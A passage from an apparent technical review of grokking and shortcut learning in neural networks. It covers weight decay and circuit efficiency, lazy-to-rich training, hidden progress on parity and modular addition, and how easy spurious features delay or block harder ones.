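Here V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised its data, V_post is the squared norm after it generalises, and the rate is the fraction of the squared norm lost per step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, so its square shrinks by about 0.2%. For addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307 on average. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.64, which gives a delay of 1,320 steps, compared with a measured delay of 950.

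The researchers also varied the weight decay, with ten runs per setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average step | V_mem | V_post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

For weight decay between 0.1 and 1, stronger decay led to earlier generalisation, as the formula predicts. The failures at 0.01 are weak evidence either way, because those runs ended after 15,000 steps and the formula predicts a delay of roughly 100,000. At 2 and above, weight decay kept the weights so small that their norm could fall little further, if at all. The three late successes at 2 are hard to reconcile with the formula, since the average norm hardly changed.

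Other results suggest that the norm is only part of the explanation. Across seven moduli, predicted and measured delays were strongly correlated (0.91), but the measured delays varied more, from 585 to 2,086 steps, compared with 1,004 to 1,679 for the predictions. For multiplication modulo 97, the logarithm in the formula was about a fifth larger than for addition, but the delay was three and a half times as long. When Truong and colleagues made the learning rate 20 times smaller, networks took about 120 times longer to generalise. They suggest that the learning rate also changes the norm at which a network memorises.

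Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026) find such a dependence in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*. They picture memorising solutions as a shell around a core of generalising solutions with smaller norms, and derive how long training takes to cross from the shell to the core. In their experiments, the norm at memorisation first fell and then rose as the learning rate increased.

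Networks may also generalise when their norm reaches a particular value. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width had similar norms when they generalised, although they took different amounts of time to get there. But in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), an extra training signal made some networks generalise sooner while increasing their norm, and when the researchers imposed the same sequence of norms on 15 ordinary runs, none generalised. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the delay-law paper, also used a control with matched norms, and concludes that a change in the network's internal representation is a more immediate signal of generalisation than the norm.

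### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' best-known example. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without it on modular addition and subtraction generalised while their weight norm rose throughout. *Two Speeds of Learning* lists further cases and concludes that a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that even when the norm does fall, generalisation could be the cause rather than the effect, because a network that has found the rule can shrink its weights without losing accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation.

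Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain the effect of weight decay differently. Once a network fits its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the output scores, usually by enlarging the weights in their current proportions, which doesn't change the network's answers. In the experiments, the updates soon pointed largely in this direction, especially in the last layers.

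The scaling eventually stops learning because of rounding. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. When the right label's score is about 16 higher than another label's, the other label's term in the softmax sum is roughly a ten-millionth of the right label's, and adding it no longer changes the total. Once this holds for all the wrong labels, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the right label's score gets no further correction. On small data sets, this can happen before test accuracy has improved at all, and the network then seems stuck in memorisation.

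Prieto and colleagues tested this by varying the numerical precision. Higher precision delayed the stop and let test accuracy rise further, while lower precision made it happen sooner. They also replaced exp(x) in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. A score of 16 then adds 17 to the sum instead of nearly nine million. With this change, networks grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay, and their norm rose substantially.

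Finally, they removed the scaling itself. If g is the slope of the loss and θ the list of all weights, their method uses only the part of the slope at right angles to the weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) × θ

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. On this account, weight decay helps because it shrinks the weights along the direction in which scaling enlarges them. This effect is delayed because scaling at first reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

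Varma and colleagues reply that weight decay is probably not the only force that favours the general rule. Gradient descent itself may also favour it, and the speed of the change would then depend on the sum of the two effects. That would explain why grokking becomes slower with less weight decay but does not always disappear. It could also explain the results from Davies and colleagues' networks, whose weight decay was negligible. However, the reply is hard to test without a way to measure gradient descent's effect.

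A stronger reply is that efficiency is the ratio of scores to norm, so a rising norm does not contradict the theory as long as the scores rise faster than they would in a memorising network of the same norm. Prieto and colleagues' last experiment can be read as support. A step at right angles to the weights cannot shorten them, so with plain gradient descent the norm cannot fall. The loss can then fall only if the network gets better scores from nearly the same norm, which favours the more efficient circuit. Prieto and colleagues also cite a proof by Lyu and Li (2020) that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing the right label's lead relative to the size of the weights. They argue that rounding can stop this process early. On this reading, efficiency determines which solution training favours and weight decay keeps training going long enough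 to reach it, so the two accounts are compatible.

This reply no longer includes the claim that weight decay is necessary, and it explains the delay differently. Varma and colleagues assume that the general rule is slow to learn but don't explain why. If a network can learn the rule within 400 steps once scaling is impossible, much of the delay may come from updates that only make the network more confident. This evidence comes mostly from small networks and tasks with an exact rule. Prieto and colleagues' analysis of scaling also applies fully only to networks in which enlarging the weights enlarges all the scores in proportion.

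Weight decay may still matter after a network has generalised. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay grokked, then later stopped generalising as its norm kept rising. The same kind of network kept its test accuracy when trained with a weight decay of 0.01.

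## The view that generalisation waits for the network to change its features

A network may be slow to learn a general rule because it can fit the training data without one. If the features produced by its random starting weights are enough to memorise the training labels but don't help compute the rule, test accuracy cannot rise until training changes those features.

### Lazy and rich training

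For a given input, the slope of a network's output with respect to one weight measures how strongly a small change in that weight would move the output. There is one slope for every weight, and each depends on the input, so the slopes are themselves features. As long as the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + Σ slope_j(x) × (w_j − w₀_j)

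where the sum runs over all the weights and the slopes are those of the untrained network. This is a linear model whose inputs are the slopes. Training then only adjusts how much each fixed feature counts, which researchers call lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the slopes, so the network acquires new features.

The neural tangent kernel, which Hermann and colleagues used to analyse shortcuts, adds up the products of the slopes for two inputs:

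K(x, x′) = Σ slope_j(x) × slope_j(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how a small training step on x′ changes the network's output for x. In lazy training, the kernel keeps its initial value, so the network's output for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example under the untrained network's kernel. In rich training, the kernel changes, and so do the similarities between inputs.

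A model with two weights can show both regimes. Its output is (a² − b²) × x, and the labels require a² − b² = 1. Both weights start at the same value, and gradient descent takes very small steps.

| Starting value | Final a | Final b | Slope for a at x = 1, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 | 20 | 20.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Both versions fit the labels exactly. When the weights start at 10, changing each by 0.25% is enough, and the slopes hardly change. When they start at 0.1, the slope for *a* grows tenfold.

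The difference matters once there are many input values, each with its own pair of weights. If all the weights start large, the model learns equally fast from every input value and spreads its weight over all those that correlate with the label in the training set. If they start small, each pair learns faster as it grows, so the weight ends up on the few input values that predict the label best.

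### What lengthens or removes the delay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it first fits its labels lazily and changes its features later. Their main example is small enough to analyse. Each input is a list of D random numbers, and the target is ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed direction. A network with N units computes

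f(x) = (α/N) Σ [h_i + (ε/2) h_i²], with h_i = w_i·x

The output scale α controls laziness, because a large α lets a tiny change in the weights fit the labels. The value of ε sets how strongly the units respond to squares, and so how well the starting features suit the task.

In lazy training, the strength that the starting kernel gives a function sets how fast the network learns it. This strength is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for most quadratic ones, so with D = 100 and ε = 1 the network learns linear functions 50 times faster than most quadratic ones. The target has no linear part, so any linear function that the network fits comes from chance correlations in the training set. Learning the target with the starting kernel would take on the order of 5,000 examples, while a network that turns its weights towards β needs on the order of 100. If the training set is between these two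 sizes, the network has to change its features to generalise.

Kumar and colleagues trained such networks with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Test loss rose while the network fitted a linear function, then fell after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs as the weights turned towards β. The weight norm increased. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. When α was very large, the final test loss stayed high because the features never changed. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but reduced the final test loss, because a network with poor starting features has to learn better ones.

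Grokking also depended on the amount of data and the starting weights. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 its test loss fell along with its training loss. Adding even a small part of the final solution to the starting weights prevented the early rise in test loss. In another experiment, the labels came from the starting kernel's strongest, 70th strongest or 100th strongest function. The network learned the strongest at once, grokked the 70th and never generalised on the 100th.

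Kumar and colleagues also varied α on other tasks. A two-layer network grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay, again while its norm rose, and changing α lengthened or removed the delay. Changing α had the same effect on a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay and a variant of Adam. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) had produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights, and Kumar and colleagues removed it by lowering α without changing those weights. They conclude that a large starting norm delays generalisation because it makes the network lazy, as a large output scale does.

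### A proof of an early and a late solution

These experiments link the delay to laziness but don't prove that a network must pass from one solution to another. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove this for networks that start with large weights and train with weak weight decay. Their theorem covers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L.

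The starting weights are α times a fixed list of numbers (here α scales the weights, not the output). Weight decay of strength λ shrinks them to about α × exp(−λt) by time t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, but their direction hardly changes. While this factor is large, it amplifies the output so much that a tiny change of direction fits every label. The network therefore behaves like a linear classifier on its starting slopes. The amplification is gone when the factor reaches 1, at

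t = (1/λ) × ln α

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, this happens at time 4,605. Doubling the weight decay halves that time, while doubling the starting weights adds only 693 to it.

Just before this time, the network gives the same answers as the best linear classifier on its starting slopes. Shortly after, it reaches weights that meet the basic mathematical conditions for the largest margin. The margin is the right label's smallest lead on any training example, relative to the size of the weights. As α grows, the switch takes up a smaller share of the total time. This explains why the improvement can be sudden, which a gradual fall in weight norm does not explain on its own. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every answer unchanged, so a small norm cannot by itself make a network generalise.

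Lyu and colleagues illustrate the switch with the many-input version of the two-weight model above. Each input had 100,000 values of +1 or −1, three of which determined the label, and there were 256 training examples. The starting kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by counting matching values and subtracting mismatches. The three relevant values can change this count by at most 3 in either direction, while chance matches and mismatches among the rest typically change it by about 316. The early solution therefore reflects almost nothing of the rule. The late solution puts its weight on only a few input values, and test accuracy rose to 100%.

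A second example was a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries visible. The early solution fits those entries and fills every other cell with zero. Training loss reached its minimum within about ten steps, but test loss fell only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, a fair match given that it is exact only as α becomes very large.

The later solution can generalise worse than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues built a data set whose true rule used all the input values and left a wide gap between the two classes. The network reached 100% test accuracy early, then fell to nearly 50% as it moved to a solution that relied on fewer values. They call this misgrokking. The theorem explains the order in which a network reaches the two solutions, but whether the later one generalises better depends on the task.

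It is also limited to smooth networks, which excludes ReLU units, and to networks whose output is zero at the start. The conditions met by the late solution don't guarantee the largest possible margin. When Lyu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on modular addition without weight decay, it still generalised eventually, but test accuracy rose gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise derives a fast approach to the lazy solution and a slow drift to the rich one, and treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change.

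### Whether the general rule is absent or growing unseen

In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the network stays close to the kernel solution until shortly before the switch. If ordinary networks did the same, the general rule would be practically absent until test accuracy was about to rise, whereas on the learning-speed view it would have been growing all along. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish these views, because it can stay flat after test loss has started to change, as it did in one of Kumar and colleagues' runs on modular addition.

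In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) looked for unseen growth in networks trained on parity problems with k relevant values. In most of their experiments the network received new examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise. Even so, error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if the network were searching at random for the relevant values. Runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times even with different examples, which suggests steady progress from a given starting point.

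Barak and colleagues trace this progress to the slope of the loss, which from the first step is slightly larger, on average, for weights attached to the relevant values. Training amplifies this difference. They analyse it in a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions, each computed from a separate part of the input. If k = 3 and each function has a correlation of 0.1 with its relevant value, the output's correlation with the label is 0.1³, or 0.001. The output's correlation is still only 0.125 when each function's correlation reaches 0.5, and it is 0.73 when they reach 0.9. The functions can therefore improve a great deal before the output becomes useful. They prove that, for large problems, this kind of network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

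This result supports the lazy-to-rich account's claim that networks need to change their features, but not its claim that the change comes late. Some of the networks that learned parity had very few units, and one had only a single unit. No fixed kernel of that size could represent all such problems well, so these networks had to change their features to succeed, and they began to do so at the start of training. The long plateau is not inevitable, since error fell steadily from the start in wider networks with polynomial units. Barak and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on small fixed data sets, but their main evidence comes from networks that never overfitted.

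For networks that do memorise first, the best-known evidence comes from modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as a rotation. At the simplest frequency, one unit corresponds to 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 60 becomes 191.2 degrees and 70 becomes 223.0. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. This is the right answer, because 60 + 70 = 130 leaves remainder 17. The score for each possible answer c is

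score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k. Every term equals 1 for the correct answer. With a single frequency the runner-up would score 0.998, so the network combines several to separate the right answer from the others.

After identifying these key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tested for them at earlier checkpoints using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing all the other frequencies, so it is low only if the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies, so it is high if the network depends on them. Both measures showed continuous progress towards the general method before test accuracy rose.

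The researchers divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During circuit formation, the general method grows while test performance hardly improves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains that the memorised answers act as noise that hides the general method until cleanup removes them. Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency theory predicts this removal under weight decay.

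*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Frequencies that end up strong must have grown at some point, so only the timing of their growth is informative. Lyu and colleagues also object that the measures don't explain why the growth happens. Still, the timing is evidence against the view that the network keeps its starting features until test accuracy jumps.

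### Representations and the last layer

The frequency measures work only for tasks whose solution is already known. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden progress without assuming a particular solution. They divided each network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder, which is everything before the last layer, turns an input into a list of values called its representation. The readout, which is the last layer, turns those values into scores.

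They assessed representations by their critical dimension. To estimate it, one projects the representations onto a limited number of random directions and checks whether a linear classifier can still separate two classes. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions at which the classifier succeeds half the time. A low value means that the classes are far enough apart to stay separable after a large loss of information. If the encoder changed only when the network began to generalise, the critical dimension would stay level until then.

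It fell before test accuracy started to rise in all six combinations they tested, which were modular addition, permutation composition and parity, each with a plain network and a transformer. This early fall made up 20% to 80% of the total fall when measured on training inputs, and 5% to 50% when measured on test inputs. The test figures are better evidence, because a network could separate its training examples by memorising them. A share of 50% is hard to reconcile with a late start to feature learning, but 5% is close to what the lazy-to-rich account predicts.

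The early improvement need not come from learning the full rule. Merrill and colleagues found that a network learned that order doesn't matter in addition before it learned to add. That shortcut cannot explain Chou and colleagues' result for addition, because their data contained each pair of numbers in only one order. Other partial rules are possible, and the critical dimension does not distinguish between them.

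While the encoder was slowly improving, the training signal to the last layer mostly favoured the examples it had already seen. The researchers measured how closely similarity between representations matched the labels, with high scores when inputs with the same label had similar representations. Under simplifying assumptions, this score is proportional to how fast a new last layer would begin to reduce the loss. The score was higher for training inputs than for test inputs, and the gap was typically widest after the network had fitted its training set and before it began to generalise. The gap then shrank.

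The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. But five of the six comparisons used more training data, which could narrow the gap by itself. In the sixth, which used a transformer trained on addition, the researchers changed only the output scale and, with it, the learning rate.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a similar split between training and test inputs with another measure. They approximate each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s_i, and calculate

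effective parameters = n × Σ s_i²

averaged over a set of inputs. If the network averages all n labels equally, the result is 1, and if it copies a single label, the result is n. In both grokking and double descent, the values for training and test inputs moved apart. A network can thus be using its training labels in a more complex way for one set of inputs than for the other, which a single measure of its overall complexity would miss.

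### Delayed generalisation in linear models

The derivatives of a linear model's output with respect to its weights are just its inputs, so it has no features to change and its kernel stays fixed throughout training. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) shows that such a model can still fit its training set long before it reaches its best test accuracy. This delay can occur under plain gradient descent without weight decay, whether the starting weights are large or small.

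The model's score is w·x + b, where b shifts the boundary between the classes. In the data studied, the best boundary has b = 0. At first, all the training examples influence b. As the model becomes confident about most of them, the few examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. If one class has more of these, they push b away from zero, and test accuracy can fall.

Recovery is slow because b settles at a fixed value while the length of w grows only with the logarithm of time. The boundary's distance from its best position is b divided by the length of w. Suppose that b has settled at 2 and that w has length ln t at step t. The distance is then 0.5 at step 55, 0.25 at about step 3,000 and 0.125 at about step 8.9 million. Each halving squares the number of steps. Test examples on the wrong side of the boundary stay misclassified until it has moved past them.

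Musat's two-weight model, which generalises late under weight decay, is also linear. Feature learning therefore cannot be necessary for every case of delayed generalisation, as a universal version of the lazy-to-rich account would require. But the linear result does not explain the cases that the account was meant for. A slightly misplaced boundary affects only test examples close to it, whereas a transformer learning modular division initially gets nearly all its test answers wrong.

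### What the lazy-to-rich account keeps

Kumar and colleagues had already found an exception in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which grokked even though its loss quickly departed from that of its linear approximation. They call the move from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not a necessary mechanism for grokking. Chou and colleagues also cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that the tangent kernel changes noticeably before grokking begins. Outside grokking, Jeffares and colleagues trained an ordinary three-layer network on handwritten digits and found that a single linear approximation around the starting weights was far less accurate than one updated at every step.

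The account's claim about the role of the output scale is better supported, and it does not require a period in which features stay fixed. When Kumar and colleagues changed the output scale α, they also divided the learning rate by α² so that the network's output would begin to change at the same rate in every run. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to α, so the weights move at a rate proportional to 1/α. Making α ten times smaller therefore makes the weights, and with them the features, change ten times faster relative to the output. A network is lazy in these experiments to the extent that its features change slowly relative to its output, so a lazy network can still learn features.

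On this reading, the account is close to the learning-speed view, and Kumar and colleagues say their results agree with those of Davies and colleagues. The account also offers a reason why the slow pattern is learned slowly, whereas Davies and colleagues' model leaves that speed as a free setting. Weight decay has a different role in this account. It constantly pulls on every weight, which disturbs the starting features and speeds up their replacement. In the transformer experiment, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

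The view also remains right that the match between the task and the starting features matters. If the starting kernel would need far more data than the network has, as in the quadratic task, the network must change its features to generalise, however early the change begins. Researchers can measure this match before training by comparing the untrained network's kernel with the labels. However, Kumar and colleagues do not derive how much data or training time a network needs before it generalises.

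## The view that easy patterns keep harder ones from being learned

In the explanations so far, a network usually learns the slower patterns if it trains for long enough. On the fourth view it may never learn them, because gradient descent learns from errors and an easy pattern can remove nearly all of those errors. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it has almost no errors left to learn chess from.

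### How one pattern starves another

Take a task with two labels, +1 and −1. An example's margin m is the network's score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the network is right and grows as the network becomes more confident. The usual classification loss for two labels, the logistic loss, is log(1 + exp(−m)). Its slope gives the strength with which the example pulls on the weights:

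pull = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

The pull is 0.5 at a margin of m = 0, 0.047 at m = 3 and 0.0025 at m = 6. The training signal for any weight is the sum of these pulls across examples, each multiplied by that weight's effect on the example's margin. If an easy pattern has given every example a margin of 6, a second pattern gets about 1/200 of the signal it would have had at the start.

The pull never reaches zero, so in principle the second pattern is only slowed down, but the slowdown can be enormous. Suppose a linear model has two features that both predict the label perfectly, one equal to the label and the other a tenth of it. If both weights start at zero, the weaker feature always contributes 1/101 of the margin. On its own, it would reach a margin of 3 at time 2,209, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Alongside the stronger feature, it contributes a margin of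 3 only when the total margin reaches 303, at about time 10¹³¹.

Exceptions to the easy pattern change this. Suppose it gives the wrong label for a share q of the examples, and the network has settled on the level of confidence that minimises the loss. The margin is then log((1 − q)/q) where the pattern is right and minus that where it is wrong. Each example of the first sort pulls with strength q and each exception with strength 1 − q, so

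average pull = (1 − q) × q + q × (1 − q) = 2q(1 − q)

This signal is 0.18 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, and 0.02 when 1% are. Training keeps providing it for learning a harder pattern that is always right, unless the network memorises the exceptions one by one.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a milder effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the stricter definition in *Gradient Starvation*, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens in a lazily trained network with two labels and weight decay, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the same examples. Each weight settles where weight decay balances the remaining gradient from the loss, so a weaker gradient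 leaves the response permanently smaller. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and a reduced response can still be useful.

A small experiment in the same paper shows a much larger effect. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to leave a narrow straight gap between the crescents, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, Adam and other architectures did not restore the curved boundary.

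Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores did let the network learn the harder pattern. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which large scores weaken the pull. The researchers note that starvation can also be useful when the easy pattern holds on new data, because it may keep the network from overfitting through weaker patterns.

Their test on coloured digits is harder to interpret. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so digit shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour predicted it about 85% of the time in training and 10% at test time. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the score penalty raised it to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so digit shape could outweigh them. However, even the best possible classifier for the training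 data would follow colour whenever the two features conflicted, so the ordinary network's low score does not prove starvation. The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test conditions.

### Digits above vehicles

The best-known evidence for complete blocking avoids that problem by using two features that each predict the label perfectly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, introduced the images of a 0 or 1 above a car or truck that Vasudeva and colleagues later adapted. In the original version, those two features were the digit and the vehicle. To find out which one a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each image with a randomly chosen digit or vehicle, so that half no longer carried information about the label.

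Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles left their scores almost unchanged. One of the four designs reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and found about 48% accuracy with random digits and 99.9% with random vehicles.

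Shah and colleagues also showed that blocking can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its best decision boundary needs. In one artificial data set, a single threshold on one input value gave the right label for 95% of examples. Any one of the other input values was enough to determine the label every time, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands. Networks trained on this data relied only on the simple value and got about 95% of test examples right. When trained without the simple value, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100%.

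The networks reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data. The simple value alone cannot account for accuracy that high, so the networks had probably memorised most of the exceptions. Memorising them removes the errors that would otherwise have pushed the networks towards using the banded values. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay did not change the outcome.

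In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer network on the digits and vehicles. After ordinary training, swapping the digit for the other class's digit made the network wrong on nearly every image, while swapping the vehicle made no difference. This confirms the 2020 result. Yunis then retrained the network from new starting weights over many rounds. After each round, Yunis found the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and barred the network from using them in later rounds. Eventually the network relied on the vehicles, and swapping them caused errors on more than 60% of images.

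The network and the images were the same throughout, so neither the network's capacity nor a lack of data can explain why it had ignored the vehicles before. But accuracy on new images fell over the rounds, so the vehicles were a poor replacement for the digits. Yunis also used probes to read the vehicle from the middle layers, and they were right 65% of the time for early rounds and 69% for late ones, compared with 50% for guessing. There was no comparison with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 65% came from training.

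### Unlearned or unused

If a network's outputs do not depend on a pattern, the pattern may be unlearned, meaning that training has added no information about it to the network's internal values. It may also be unused, meaning that a probe can decode it from those values. Randomising half of an image cannot distinguish these cases.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of networks on balanced data to test whether the networks had learned the harder pattern. The top half of each image was again a 0 or a 1. The bottom half was a 7 or a 9 in one data set, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the last. When the top half predicted the label perfectly, the networks got every image in their worst group wrong before retraining. After retraining, they could tell 7s from 9s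 and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but had difficulty telling cars from trucks.

When the top half predicted the label correctly 99% or 95% of the time, the retrained layer did almost as well on all three data sets as a network trained only on the bottom halves. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a harder feature can usually be decoded unless the shortcut is perfect and the gap in difficulty is as large as the one between digits and vehicles. Starvation is compatible with this finding, because every useful pattern receives some signal before the margins grow.

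Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds photographs whose background always matched the bird. It classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network seems to have learned features of the birds that it did not use when the scenery was present, but it may have learned them during earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds. The paired images are better evidence because those networks started from random weights.

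A network can also lose a harder feature before the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on data with and without a shortcut. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature. So if a probe of the last layer's input fails to find a pattern, that is weak evidence that the whole network has learned nothing about it.

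### Delayed

An easy pattern may also only delay a harder one, so that the network's outputs come to follow the harder pattern later in the same run. The clearest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who trained networks on parity tasks with new examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Even when the spurious feature matched the label in 99% of examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

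Networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler, although a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one still caused a noticeable delay. Making the spurious feature more predictive had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which learning time rose steeply. When the data set was limited, slower learning was associated with worse final performance. Shah and colleagues also used a limited data set, so their networks may have memorised the exceptions to the shortcut. This may explain why a shortcut with 5% exceptions blocked learning of the harder pattern in their study, while one with 1% only delayed it in this one. The two studies also used different tasks, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

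Networks can also learn the core and spurious features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this with functions built up in steps, in which learning an easy part helps with learning the next.

The same order appears in images. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network learned the colour of digits almost at once, and their shape became dominant only later. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, separated birds from backgrounds and found that a network's scores for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its scores for the bird alone. They also prove, for lazily trained networks, that a strong enough shortcut dominates early in training. Their theorem covers only this early period, so it is compatible with the shortcut either delaying the learning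 of harder patterns or blocking it.

### A proof for exclusive-or

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the competition between an easy pattern and a harder one through a whole training run. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The true label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share q of examples. The remaining values are noise. Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network are trained on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

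Training passes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each unit's output weight and its weight on the shortcut come to have the same sign. From then on, each makes the other grow.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow, but they begin far behind, because neither of the first two values predicts the label by itself. The fixed part of their growth at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 100 for inputs with 10,000 values.
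3. For most of the run, the shortcut gives nearly all examples a large margin. The pull fades, the shortcut's growth slows, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

By the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% where the shortcut is right and close to 0% on the exceptions. The proof covers training only up to that point, so it doesn't show that the network would never learn XOR. It requires small starting weights, large batches and limits on the network's width and learning rate. It also requires q to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions must become rarer as inputs get longer.

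The condition on q matters because the shortcut weights stop growing once their margin γ reaches log((1 − q)/q). If exceptions are common enough, the margin reaches this value early, and the exceptions continue to influence training. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough q, several units switched to XOR around step 500. Other units kept the shortcut, consistent with what Qiu and colleagues had found.

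For a single idealised unit whose shortcut weight has reached this balance, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long XOR takes to overtake it:

time ≈ ln(√γ / w₀) / (2q(1 − q) × γ)

w₀ is the XOR weight at the start of this period, and 2q(1 − q) is the average pull calculated above. The table uses w₀ = 0.01.

| Share of exceptions | Average pull | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 13 |
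| 1% | 0.020 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.0020 | 404 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 3,100 |

As q approaches zero, the time grows without limit, so in this model delay gradually becomes blocking. Whether a researcher sees delay or blocking depends on how long the training run lasts. There is still no proof for a full network with a constant share of exceptions.

### Why the slow pattern wins in grokking

Grokking, in which a network first memorises its training set and later switches to the general rule, seems to contradict this view. Once the network fits every training example, it should get almost no signal to learn the rule.

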